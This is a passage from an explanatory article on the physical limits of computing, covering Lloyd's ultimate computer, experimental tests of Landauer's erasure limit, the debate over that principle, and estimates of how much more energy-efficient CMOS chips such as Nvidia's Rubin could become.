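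Each bit in the ball could flip about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times per second. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross ten centimetres, so a bit would flip nearly ten billion times before a signal from the other side arrived. Such a machine would suit only work that splits into parts with little need to communicate. Compressing it would shorten the delays but reduce its memory. At the extreme, a one-kilogram black hole would perform the same number of operations per second on only 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, and signals would cross it in about the time a bit takes to flip. The black hole would also evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

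### Errors and heat

Lloyd assumes that the computer works reversibly, so only correcting errors has to release heat. The machine radiates away the discarded information about each error. A one-litre cube has a surface of 0.06 square metres, which at 587 million kelvin can emit about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits per second. The machine performs almost ten billion times as many operations per second, so it overheats unless fewer than about one operation in ten billion goes wrong.

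Even at that error rate, the surface would give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun. The computer would need to replace its whole mass-energy every 0.2 nanoseconds. Lloyd concludes that a real machine would have to run well below the maximum speed.

Reilly and Lloyd (2025) extend this argument in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*. Correcting errors takes a steady supply of blank bits, so the physical memory a computation uses up grows in proportion to its length, however rare the errors are. A black hole performs so many operations for each bit it can hold that Reilly and Lloyd consider error correction intractable even for very small ones.

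### Comparison with a chip and with solid matter

Nvidia's Rubin performs 3.5 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per second. Lloyd's operations are changes to single bits, and Ho and colleagues' estimates give a range of 30 to 3,000 of these per multiplication. If the chip weighs one kilogram with its packaging and cooling plate, it performs between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ bit operations per second per kilogram, which is 31 to 33 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's computer. Including its share of the rack would widen the gap by perhaps one more order of magnitude.

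Much of this gap disappears if the machine has to remain solid. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains about 10²⁵ atoms. Lloyd supposes that each atom stores one bit and that the electrical and magnetic forces between nuclei and electrons flip it about 10¹⁵ times per second. The kilogram would then perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

| One kilogram of | Bits changing at once | Changes per bit per second | Operations per second |
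|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation in one litre | 2 × 10³¹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Solid matter, one bit per atom | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴⁰ |
| Rubin at 4 bits, with a clock of about 2 billion cycles per second | 5 × 10⁸ to 5 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁹ | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ |

Requiring the computer to stay solid removes almost 11 of the 31 to 33 orders of magnitude, because it limits the usable energy. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, flipping a bit 10¹⁵ times per second takes about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, roughly the energy of a chemical bond. An atom's share of the kilogram's mass-energy is about 50 billion times that, and no solid could hold so much energy in usable form.

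A gap in speed of 20 to 22 orders of magnitude remains. The speed of each switch accounts for fewer than six of these, and the rest come from how few bits a kilogram of hardware changes at once. Lloyd thinks memory is easier to improve than speed, since experiments already store bits on single atoms, and the ball of radiation would hold only two million times as many bits as matter storing one bit per atom.

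The solid machine also has severe problems. Reading even 10²³ bits one after another at a trillion bits per second would take thousands of years. Heat is a tighter constraint, because even at the Landauer limit the machine could erase at most one bit per 3 × 10¹⁶ operations if it had to stay below one kilowatt at room temperature.

### How far the argument holds

Lloyd's figure of 5 × 10⁵⁰ requires turning all of the mass into usable energy, which nobody knows how to do. Fusing hydrogen into helium, as the Sun does, converts only 0.7% of the mass into energy. Ordinary matter consists mostly of protons and neutrons, and in every process that physicists have observed, their total number, counting antiparticles as negative, stays the same, so a kilogram of them can't simply become light. Lloyd sets this rule aside, arguing that black holes could form and evaporate inside the computer, and that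 evaporation would not preserve the number. The memory figure depends on the same assumption.

The theorem limits how fast a system can change, but it doesn't provide a design for a computer. Most changes compute nothing useful. A hot gas, for example, passes through distinguishable states very quickly, but to use it as a computer, someone would have to set its starting state, control its interactions and read out the result. Lloyd argues that most physical systems with controllable interactions can in principle carry out any computation, but leaves open whether anyone could control matter under such extreme conditions.

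The theorem may not strictly limit computing speed. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, questions the assumption that each logical operation must take the machine to a distinguishable state. He describes a quantum computer with an internal clock that records which step the computation has reached. The clock is in a broad wave spread over many steps at once. As the wave moves, the machine completes the whole computation while passing through only about three fully distinguishable states, however many operations it contains. The ratio of speed to energy can then grow without limit.

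Jordan doesn't conclude that computers could be infinitely fast. A limit probably returns under further physical assumptions, such as a maximum density of bits combined with a maximum signal speed, or perhaps a maximum strength for the forces between the parts. It is also unknown whether Jordan's scheme could survive noise. For solid matter, the limits on density and signal speed together give a maximum rate of computation that doesn't rely on the theorem. In a litre holding 10²⁵ atoms, neighbours are about half a nanometre apart, and light takes 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds to travel between them. If every operation needs a signal between neighbours, the kilogram can perform at most a few times 10⁴² operations per second. That is several hundred times Lloyd's estimate for solid matter, but far below 5 × 10⁵⁰.

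Lloyd answers the objection that such limits are unattainable by pointing to small quantum systems that already reach the speed limit. In nuclear magnetic resonance experiments, the spin of one atomic nucleus stores one bit. A magnetic field flips the spin in exactly πħ/2E, where E is the energy of the interaction between the spin and the field.

Later experiments support this. Ness, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Observing crossover between quantum speed limits*, suddenly shifted the light trap that held single atoms and tracked how quickly each atom's state moved away from its starting state. In all 34 versions of the experiment, the atoms obeyed both the Mandelstam–Tamm limit and the Margolus–Levitin limit. They came close to the Mandelstam–Tamm limit but did not reach it, because only a system with two energy levels can. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate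 of quantum dynamics*, had proved that a system attains the combined limit only when its energy spread equals its average energy. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum highway*, met that condition with a superconducting qubit, a small circuit that acts as a quantum bit. The qubit reached a state distinguishable from its starting state in about 40 nanoseconds, the shortest time the limit allows.

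These results show that operations can reach the theorem's rate for the energy that takes part in them, but not that a machine can use its mass-energy to compute. A time of 40 nanoseconds corresponds to an energy of 4 × 10⁻²⁷ joules, and the mass-energy of a single hydrogen atom is almost 4 × 10¹⁶ times as large. Reilly and Lloyd therefore say that quantum computers reach the limit if E includes only the energy of the interactions that operate the gates.

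Ordinary chips fall well short of the limit even on this narrower measure. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a transistor of the 5-nanometre generation uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation. That energy would allow 6 × 10¹⁷ changes per second, about 300 million times the rate of a two-gigahertz clock.

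## The least energy needed to erase a bit

The limits on speed and memory don't determine how much of its energy a computer must lose as heat, but in 1961 Landauer gave a minimum for steps that discard information. Landauer's limit is kT ln 2 of heat per erased bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) reports that John von Neumann had raised the question of a minimum in lectures in 1948.

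### A molecule in a divided box

In principle, a box containing a single gas molecule, with a removable partition across the middle, can store one bit. The molecule is in the left half for a 0 and in the right half for a 1. The surroundings keep the box at temperature T. Erasing the bit means bringing the molecule to the left half, using the same steps whichever half it started in.

First, someone pulls out the partition, so the molecule can move through the whole box. Next, they slowly push in a piston from the right until it reaches the middle. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, and in a volume V it exerts an average pressure of kT/V. Halving the volume against this pressure takes kT ln 2 of work. A gas molecule's average energy depends only on the temperature, which has not changed, so all the work leaves the box as heat. Finally, they put the partition back and withdraw the piston.

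A second argument shows that no other method can release less heat. Erasure halves the number of states available to the molecule, which could be in either half before and can be only in the left half afterwards. The memory's entropy, k ln W for W states, therefore falls by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall on average, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain that much entropy by absorbing kT ln 2 of heat. This argument doesn't depend on gases or pistons, so it applies to any kind of memory.

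At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine that erased 10²¹ bits every second at the limit would give off about 3 watts of heat. At 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, the limit is 4.0 × 10⁻²³ joules, lower by a factor of 71.

The full amount applies only when 0 and 1 are equally likely and the erasure always succeeds. If it succeeds with probability p, the minimum is

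kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

An erasure procedure that works 95% of the time can release as little as 0.49 kT of heat, compared with 0.69 kT for a perfect one. At a 50% success rate the minimum is zero, because the bit is as random afterwards as it was before.

### The cost of reliability and speed

A useful bit must also keep its value. Designers separate its two states with an energy barrier, but random thermal motion occasionally carries the bit over it. The chance of crossing a barrier of height E is about exp(−E/kT) per attempt. In the table, the assumed rate is a trillion attempts per second at 300 kelvin.

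| Barrier | Energy in joules | Chance of an error per attempt | Average time until an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| kT ln 2 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 in 2 | 2 picoseconds |
| 20 kT | 8.3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | half a millisecond |
| 40 kT | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.7 days |
| 60 kT | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9 × 10⁻²⁷ | 3.6 million years |

A bit protected only by the Landauer energy would therefore be useless as a memory. A barrier of 40 kT, 58 times the limit, keeps a single bit safe for days, but a billion such bits would have about 4,000 errors per second. Raising the barrier by only 2.3 kT makes errors ten times rarer.

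The heat can be less than the height of the barrier. A device can lower the barrier, move the bit and raise the barrier again, recovering most of the energy. Ordinary chips don't do this, so they lose at least as much energy as they use to keep the bit stable.

Faster erasure releases more heat beyond the Landauer limit. Pushing an object through a fluid takes a force proportional to its speed, so moving it a fixed distance in half the time wastes twice as much energy. For slow erasures, the extra heat is therefore inversely proportional to the time taken, and only an infinitely slow erasure can reach the limit.

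### The first tests, with a glass bead

Nobody tested the principle directly for half a century, because the heat from erasing one bit is far too small for a thermometer to measure. Physicists eventually tested it by tracking a particle's path. If they know the force on the particle at every moment, they can calculate the work done on it and the heat it gives to its surroundings.

In 2012 a group in Lyon did this with a glass bead two micrometres wide in water. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes the experiment. A laser beam jumped 10,000 times per second between two points about a micrometre apart, creating two traps with a barrier between them. At full laser power the barrier was more than 8 kT high, and the bead would have crossed it unaided about once every 3,000 seconds. To erase the bit, the experimenters dimmed the laser until the barrier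 was about 2.2 kT and the crossing time was 10 seconds. They then moved the water cell so that the flow dragged the bead towards the chosen trap, and raised the barrier again. The two crossing times differ by a factor of 300, close to the factor of 330 that the exponential rule predicts.

The average heat fell as the erasure became slower. Bérut and colleagues fitted a curve to the results, which levelled off at 0.72 kT for infinitely slow erasure, very near the predicted 0.69 kT. The heat above that level was 8.15 kT divided by the duration in seconds. At 30 seconds the curve still gives about 0.96 kT, so the close agreement depends on extrapolation.

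The test had other weaknesses. The bead ended up in the right trap at most about 95% of the time, because it could escape while the barrier was rising. The average heat included only the successful runs. The experimenters also didn't measure the heat from changing the barrier, which they estimated from simulations to be about a tenth of the limit. Individual runs often released less heat than the limit, and in some the bead absorbed heat from the water. This doesn't contradict the principle, which applies to the average over many runs.

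Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, prevented the escapes. They used a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres wide and no physical traps. Every 10 milliseconds, a computer located the particle in a camera image, calculated the force it would feel if there were two traps, and applied that force with electrodes. This allowed a barrier 13 kT high, and every erasure succeeded. The work, extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT.

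The experimenters also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but didn't tilt the particle towards either side. The particle ended in a random half, so the procedure erased nothing. The work was 0.05 ± 0.03 kT, compatible with zero. The work needed for erasure therefore came from forcing two possible states into one, not merely from manipulating the particle.

### Nanomagnets and memory cells

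Beads in water are too large and slow for computing. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (Hong, Lambson and colleagues, 2014) tested nickel–iron alloy magnets less than 100 nanometres across. Each magnet was slightly elongated, so its magnetisation tended to point one way or the other along the long axis. One magnetic field, applied across that axis, removed the barrier between the two directions, and another along the axis then set every magnet to 1. The experimenters measured the magnetisation of about 10,000 magnets at once from the laser light the magnets reflected. From this they calculated how much energy each magnet had absorbed from the fields.

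The average over five trials was (6.1 ± 1.4) × 10⁻²¹ joules, about twice the limit and slightly more than two standard deviations above it. A second set of runs gave (4.2 ± 0.9) × 10⁻²¹ joules. Hong and colleagues attribute the excess mainly to magnets that were about one degree out of line. The results fit the principle but test it less precisely than the feedback trap did. In the second set, the experimenters also heated the magnets from 300 to 400 kelvin, which should raise the limit by a third, but the variation between runs hid any increase.

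The figures also leave out the energy used to produce the magnetic fields, as IEEE Spectrum pointed out when the work appeared in a journal in 2016. The same year, Neri and López-Suárez came close to the limit with a tiny mechanical device (*Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*).

Engineers at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT have since tested DRAM, the standard main memory in computers, which stores each bit as charge on a capacitor accessed through a transistor. For *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025), Shimizu, Chida and colleagues built a very small silicon cell with a sensor beside it that could detect single electrons. They erased the cell 1,998 times at 300 kelvin, counting the electrons that moved on and off the capacitor. The heat released stayed above the Landauer limit however slowly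 they erased the bit.

This is because the cell and the bead hold their bits differently. The bead can rest in either of two traps, but a capacitor's energy has a single minimum, at a charge set by the voltage on the wire that feeds it. A stored 0 or 1 stays away from that minimum only because the transistor blocks the electrons. An erasure begins by setting the wire to a middle voltage, and the stored charge then moves to the minimum and releases its energy as heat. Slowing the electrons changes how long this takes but not how much heat they release.

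*Charge discreteness and the energy efficiency of information erasure* (Shimizu, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the heat lost in erasing a bit depends on the permitted error rate. For a capacitor that holds many electrons, the heat is ½kTz², where z is how many standard deviations each stored charge lies from the boundary between 0 and 1.

| Chance of an erasure error | Heat released | Multiple of the limit for perfect erasure |
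|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7 kT | 4 |
| 1 in a million | 11 kT | 16 |
| 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 37 kT | 53 |

The last row uses the error rate of a 40 kT barrier, and the heat is nearly 40 kT. So in this kind of memory, almost all the energy that protects the bit turns into heat.

In this model, a cell can still approach the limit if its capacitor is so small or so cold that only two charge states matter, because it then behaves like a memory with two stable states. NTT's experimental cell would have to be cooled below about 25 kelvin. At room temperature, its capacitance would have to be less than an attofarad, roughly a tenth of its present value. Reading the bit would then mean detecting a single electron, which is much harder than reading an ordinary DRAM cell.

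### A superconducting vortex

In October 2026 physicists reported a much smaller and faster kind of bit. A magnetic field can enter some superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, as thin threads, each surrounded by a circulating current called a vortex. Defects in the material hold the vortex in place, so its position at one of two defects a few nanometres apart can represent 0 or 1.

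Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) cooled a strip of niobium 55 nanometres thick to 4.2 kelvin and pushed a single vortex back and forth with an alternating current. A magnetic sensor on a fine tip, 300 nanometres above the strip, could detect movements of less than a nanometre. When the vortex has to jump a barrier, its movement lags behind the force, and the experimenters used this lag to calculate the work done in each cycle. In the pair of defects that required the least work, strongly driven cycles took as little as four times the Landauer limit, or 1.6 × 10⁻²² joules.

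A driven cycle differs from an erasure because the vortex jumps across and back, always from a known position. An erasure needs at most one jump, and none in the half of cases where the vortex is already in the right place. When the vortex rarely jumps by itself, an erasure should therefore take a quarter of the work of a full cycle. The equipment could measure only continuous cycles, so Fridman and colleagues simulated 1,000 single erasures with a model fitted to the measurements. The simulated erasures took about five times the limit at 150,000 operations per second. The researchers expect about ten times the limit at 250 million per second, the highest speed they consider possible for this bit.

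Some slow cycles used less energy than the Landauer limit. At those speeds the vortex had time to jump between the defects by itself, so it wasn't storing anything. The first part of the cycle forced the vortex to one side and released heat. As the force weakened, the vortex's position became random again and the vortex absorbed heat, which returned most of the work.

The bit that needed the least energy was also one of the least stable. Undisturbed, its vortex jumped about 7,000 times per second, so it would hold data for only about a tenth of a millisecond. In another pair of defects, which took more work to drive, the simulated rate was about one jump in 12 days. If thermal motion gives the vortex a trillion chances to jump per second, as Fridman and colleagues assume, these rates correspond to energy barriers of about 19 and 41 kT.

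### What refrigeration does to the advantage

A refrigerator needs energy to move heat from 4.2 kelvin to room temperature. An ideal one would use 70 joules of work for every joule it removed. Including the original joule, the total is 71 times the heat released in the cold, which is also the ratio of room temperature to 4.2 kelvin. So even with ideal cooling, the minimum total energy to erase a bit at 4.2 kelvin equals the Landauer limit at room temperature.

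The vortex's simulated erasure releases 2.0 × 10⁻²² joules of heat at 4.2 kelvin, and removing that heat with an ideal refrigerator brings the total energy used to 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. That is five times the room-temperature limit, so cooling to 4.2 kelvin doesn't save energy in itself. Real refrigerators are less efficient. With one that reached a tenth of the ideal efficiency, the total would be 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 50 times the limit. A room-temperature bit that lost all the energy of a 40 kT barrier would use only slightly more.

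*'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) mentions in its headline a claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. Counting the energy used for cooling would reduce that to about 14,000-fold with an ideal refrigerator and about 1,400-fold with the less efficient refrigerator. Neither figure includes the energy used by the electronics that drive and read the vortex. The case for such a memory is better in a machine that has to be cold anyway, such as a quantum computer, where removing each joule of heat released inside the refrigerator takes many joules of work.

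### The dispute over the principle

Most physicists accept Landauer's principle, partly because it solves an old puzzle. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being that watches the molecules in a gas and opens a small door to let fast ones through one way and slow ones the other. One side becomes hot and the other cold, seemingly without any work, and an engine could run on the difference, which would break the second law of thermodynamics. Bennett argued in 1982 that the being can observe the molecules without releasing heat but must eventually erase its memory, which takes at least as much energy as the engine gains.

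Jun and colleagues cite several critics who remained unconvinced, including Owen Maroney, John Norton, and Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker. Shenker objects that logic and entropy aren't linked in the way the principle requires. She argues that whether an operation is logically irreversible depends on which physical states people label 0 and 1, while the heat it releases depends on the physical process, so logical irreversibility can't determine the amount of heat. Hemmo and Shenker go further and argue that the laws of mechanics permit Maxwell's demon.

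Norton argues that erasure leaves the entropy of the molecule in the box unchanged, because the molecule is already in one half or the other beforehand, even if nobody knows which. He says the figure of k ln 2 comes from treating a collection of boxes with different data as if it were one gas spread through a whole box. In his view, the standard procedure itself creates the entropy, by removing the partition and letting the molecule move through the whole box.

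Defenders reply that the procedure has to work for both starting positions. Someone who knows that the molecule is on the right can slide its whole compartment to the left without compressing it, which in principle takes no energy. But the same steps would move a molecule on the left to the wrong place. The laws of mechanics never turn two different microscopic states into one, so a fixed procedure that brings both starting positions to the same final position must leave the difference somewhere else. Normally the difference ends up in the random motion of the surroundings, as heat. If it remains in some readable part of the machine, the machine still has a record to erase. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) therefore presents the principle as a direct consequence of statistical physics.

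This reply works, but it narrows the claim. The limit applies to an average over data that the procedure doesn't know, not to the content of any single memory cell. The critics are also right that logical and thermodynamic irreversibility differ. When an infinitely slow erasure of a random bit releases exactly kT ln 2 of heat, the surroundings gain as much entropy as the memory loses, so the process is thermodynamically reversible even though it destroys information. Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2024), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, treat logical and thermodynamic reversibility as completely independent properties, and trace some of the confusion in earlier work to mixing them up.

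The feedback trap's control is the best experimental reply to Shenker, because the work fell almost to zero when the procedure no longer merged two states. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* similarly reports that a logically reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30 kT released only 0.01 kT, while irreversible operations released far more than the limit. No experiment can rule out an untried procedure that uses less energy, so the claim that none exists still depends on theory.

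In another objection, Norton argues that thermal fluctuations also disturb the equipment that guides each step, and that overcoming them takes much more energy than kT ln 2. The bead experiments don't test this, because they count only the heat from the particle, not the energy used by the laser, camera and computer. If Norton is right, the Landauer limit still holds as a minimum, but no complete machine can come close to it.

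### Why real computations cost more

The classic derivation assumes that an erasure can take forever and that its designers can use any physical process they like. Real computers have deadlines, clocks and fixed circuits. Since the 1990s physicists have developed stochastic thermodynamics, which keeps account of heat and entropy in small systems that change quickly and are far from equilibrium. For a computer in surroundings at a single temperature T, its basic equation is

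heat released = kT × (entropy the computer loses + entropy production),

with both entropies measured in units of k. The Landauer limit is the first term alone. Entropy production is never negative, and Wolpert and colleagues explain that almost any restriction on how the machine works makes it positive.

One source of wasted energy is a mismatch between a device and its data. Suppose an eraser releases the least possible heat for bits that are 0 half the time, but the actual bits are 0 in 90% of cases. These bits contain less information, so an eraser designed for them could release as little as 0.33 kT per bit, while the mismatched one still releases 0.69 kT. A computer with a clock can hardly avoid such waste, because it repeats the same physical process in every cycle while the statistics of its data change.

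Erasing correlated bits in separate circuits also wastes energy. If two bits are always equal, together they contain only one bit of information, and a device that handled both could erase them while releasing only kT ln 2 of heat. Two devices that each erased one bit independently would release twice that, even if both were perfect. Chips consist of small circuits that each handle only a few bits, so they can't use most correlations between bits to save energy.

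Stochastic thermodynamics also sets a minimum for the extra heat released by a fast erasure. Completely erasing a random bit produces entropy of at least 1/(2A), in units of k, where A is the average number of jumps the bit makes between its states. Half the bits start in the wrong state and have to jump at least once, so A is at least one half. An erasure with no unnecessary jumps therefore wastes at least 1 kT, which is more than the Landauer limit itself. If the bit has time for an average of 50 jumps, the minimum falls to 0.01 kT. Slower erasures allow more jumps, which agrees with the drop in the bead's extra heat when it was erased more slowly.

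A device that runs steadily must also release heat to keep its currents precise. Keeping the random variation of a current to 1% of its average requires releasing at least 20,000 kT of heat over the period of the measurement. The formula behind this figure doesn't apply directly to a switching transistor.

Living cells come much closer to the Landauer limit than chips do. Wolpert and colleagues report that ribosomes, the structures that translate genetic code into proteins, operate within about a factor of ten of it. Wolpert and colleagues also expect the unavoidable part of entropy production to become the main limit on computers as technology improves. Today's chips are still far from that point. The best transistors use 30 to 50 attojoules per switch, or 7,000 to 12,000 kT, while the mismatches and deadlines in the single-bit examples add about 1 kT or less.

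## The energy floor of ordinary silicon chips

The best CMOS transistors use 10,000 to 17,000 times the Landauer limit per switch, because they turn a bit's stored energy into heat whenever the bit changes. How far that figure can fall depends on how low the capacitances and voltage can go.

### Where the energy goes

When a CMOS gate changes a bit from 0 to 1, it draws energy CV² from the power supply. Half of this energy turns into heat while the capacitance charges. The capacitance stores the other half, which turns into heat when the gate connects it to ground.

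Some of the capacitance is in the transistors and the rest is in the interconnect, the wires between them. Wires on a chip have about 2 picofarads of capacitance per centimetre, which did not improve between 2007 and 2022, according to industry figures collected by Ho and colleagues. They estimate that the H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor. A wire of that length has a capacitance of 48 attofarads, so charging and discharging it at 0.7 volts uses about 24 attojoules. Switching the transistor uses 30 to 50 attojoules. This roughly fits the estimate by Mamaluy and colleagues that transistors and wires each account for up to half of a chip's energy use. Ho and colleagues think the wires' share has grown because transistors have shrunk while the capacitance per centimetre of wire has stayed the same.

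Longer wires use proportionally more energy. At 0.7 volts, a millimetre of wire releases about 100 femtojoules. Ho and colleagues give 600 femtojoules for sending a bit across a chip and 1 to 10 picojoules for sending it to another chip.

Chips also lose energy through currents that do no useful work. While a gate switches, its transistors briefly let current flow straight from the supply to ground. In one inverter this took 20 femtojoules, compared with 100 for charging and discharging the capacitance. Leakage through switched-off transistors could be a larger problem, because it never stops. A flat transistor that leaks 10 billionths of an ampere at 0.65 volts wastes 6.5 billionths of a watt. At that rate, 80 billion transistors, the number in an H100, would waste 520 watts, compared with the whole chip's rating of 700 watts.

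FinFETs largely solved the leakage problem. Ho and colleagues cite a type that leaks about 2 × 10⁻¹³ amperes, so 80 billion of them would waste only about a hundredth of a watt. Chips designed for speed use transistors that leak more, but Ho and colleagues conclude that leakage hardly affects the efficiency limit as long as the supply voltage doesn't fall too far.

### Why the voltage can't fall much further

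Halving the voltage would cut the energy of every switch and wire by three quarters, but the random thermal motion of electrons makes this difficult.

A transistor's gate controls the height of an energy barrier in the channel. The number of electrons with enough thermal energy to cross the barrier falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, for every kT of height. A gate voltage V can change the height by at most qV, where q is the charge of an electron. Changing the current tenfold therefore requires changing the gate voltage by at least (kT/q) ln 10, or about 60 millivolts at room temperature. The best transistors have almost reached this limit, which is nicknamed the "Boltzmann tyranny", as in the title of *2D Canonical Approach for Beating the Boltzmann Tyranny Using Memory* (2025). The limit depends only on temperature and constants of nature, so making the transistor smaller doesn't lower it.

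A logic gate also has to restore its signal. If its output changes by less than its input, the difference between 0 and 1 fades from one gate to the next. With ideal transistors, a gate needs a supply voltage of at least 2(kT/q) ln 2, or 36 millivolts, to prevent this. According to *Dissipation-Reliability Tradeoff for Stochastic CMOS Bits in Series* (2026), ordinary logic runs at 0.7 to 1 volt, or 20 to 28 times this minimum.

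Practical circuits need much more than 36 millivolts. Zhai and colleagues, whose work Ho and colleagues cite, found that a 16-bit multiplier used the least energy at about 0.2 volts. Below that, the circuit became so slow that the extra leakage during each multiplication outweighed the saving. Another analysis puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, with 0.2 to keep leakage low and another 0.3 to drive enough current. Going from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would halve the energy of each switch, and going to 0.2 would cut it twelvefold. But a chip at 0.2 volts would be much slower, so its owner would have to buy more chips to do the same work.

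Some experimental transistors avoid the 60-millivolt limit. In a tunnel transistor, electrons pass through the barrier instead of over it. A negative-capacitance transistor has a layer of ferroelectric material that amplifies the gate voltage. *2D Canonical Approach* reports laboratory devices that need as little as 2.3 millivolts for a tenfold change in current. *Sub-Thermionic Switching in a Negative-Capacitance Bandgap-Change Field-Effect Transistor* (2026) simulates a graphene device that needs 15 millivolts at room temperature, compared with more than 900 without the ferroelectric layer. Besides switching sharply, a good digital transistor must carry a large current when on and very little when off, as Mamaluy and colleagues point out. The industry's roadmap still treats such devices as a goal for electronics beyond CMOS.

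### The estimate by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu

Ho and colleagues combined these constraints into an estimate of the greatest efficiency CMOS can reach. Their definition of CMOS covers digital chips that store bits as electric charge, lose that energy at every switch, and keep memory separate from logic. It excludes analogue circuits, optical links, carbon nanotubes and adiabatic switching. Leakage being small, they add two terms:

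energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per length × wire length × number of wires × V²).

They assume that each switch charges one wire, so there are as many wires as switches. The table shows their ranges for an ideal chip doing 4-bit arithmetic alongside approximate current values.

| Quantity | Most optimistic | Least optimistic | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
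| Energy per transistor switch | 0.03 attojoules | 1 attojoule | 30 to 50 attojoules |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 | 3,000 | roughly 1,000 |
| Wire capacitance per centimetre | 0.2 picofarads | 2 picofarads | 2 picofarads |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 nanometres | 190 nanometres | 240 nanometres |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts | 0.7 volts |

The paper takes its range for the energy per switch from earlier estimates of how much energy a reliable bit needs. Where it introduces the range, it gives kT ln 2 at 300 kelvin as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, but that is the value of kT, and kT ln 2 is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The error doesn't affect the result, because the range doesn't depend on that figure.

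The number of switches comes from the 368-transistor design for a 4-bit multiplier, which has 16 AND gates with 6 transistors each, 8 full adders with 28 each and 4 half adders with 12 each. A half adder adds two bits, and a full adder adds three. Ho and colleagues round the total down to 300, since engineers can often save a few transistors by designing the circuit as a whole. Typically about a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, which gives 30. The upper figure of 3,000 assumes ten times as many transistors, to allow for control and other overheads, and assumes that they all switch.

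They assume that wire length shrinks in proportion to transistor spacing. Their lower figure corresponds to a transistor gate half a nanometre long, the size of the repeating unit in a silicon crystal. Their upper figure follows the industry's 2022 roadmap, which projects that the spacing between gates will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037.

The transistor term alone allows between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J. Multiplying out the ranges for the wires gives 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. The paper prints 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸, but its discussion of leakage uses about 10¹⁹ for the upper end, so the printed upper figure is probably another mistake.

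Ho and colleagues then repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges, treating equal ratios as equally likely. The results have a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, or 0.21 femtojoules per 4-bit operation. For 16-bit arithmetic, they divided by 16, because a multiplier's size grows with the square of its bit width, and got 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency. Allowing for the uncertainty, they estimated that efficiency could still improve 50- to 1,000-fold.

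The upper part of this range looks too optimistic. At the most optimistic values, charging a wire would take 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is less than the Landauer limit. Random thermal voltages on such a small wire would average about 0.13 volts, more than the 0.1-volt signal.

Even the middle of the range requires large changes. The geometric middle of each range for the wires is a capacitance of 0.63 picofarads per centimetre, a length of 49 nanometres and a supply of 0.24 volts. Charging a wire would then take about 0.18 attojoules, 130 times less than today. The capacitance alone would be hard to achieve. Ho and colleagues note that better insulation could reduce it at most about fourfold, because the usual insulator, silicon dioxide, has only about four times the dielectric constant of a vacuum. With the roadmap's figures, charging each wire would still take 14 attojoules, about 40% less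 than today. The roadmap covers only the next decade or so, so it doesn't refute a claim about the ultimate limit, but it shows that engineers currently know how to deliver little of the improvement.

The estimate also leaves out most of the energy used to fetch data, since it includes only the energy used by short wires like those inside an arithmetic unit. Fetching two 4-bit numbers from today's main memory takes about 40 picojoules. A chip at the estimated limit would have to use each pair about 190,000 times before the arithmetic took as much energy as the fetching. Approaching the limit in practice would therefore require much better memory as well as better logic.

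### How much room is left in late 2026

A chip's remaining gain should be measured against the limit for the same precision. The table shows this gain for Nvidia's Rubin chip at its maximum power of 2,300 watts, and for a complete rack of 72 Rubin chips, which Nvidia rates at up to 227 kilowatts. The 8-bit limit uses the same square rule as the 16-bit limit.

| Precision | Estimated CMOS limit, FLOP/J | Rubin chip, FLOP/J | Remaining gain, chip | Remaining gain, whole rack |
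|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 310-fold | 420-fold |
| 8 bits | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 7.6 × 10¹² | 150-fold | 210-fold |
| 16 bits | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 × 10¹² | 170-fold | 230-fold |

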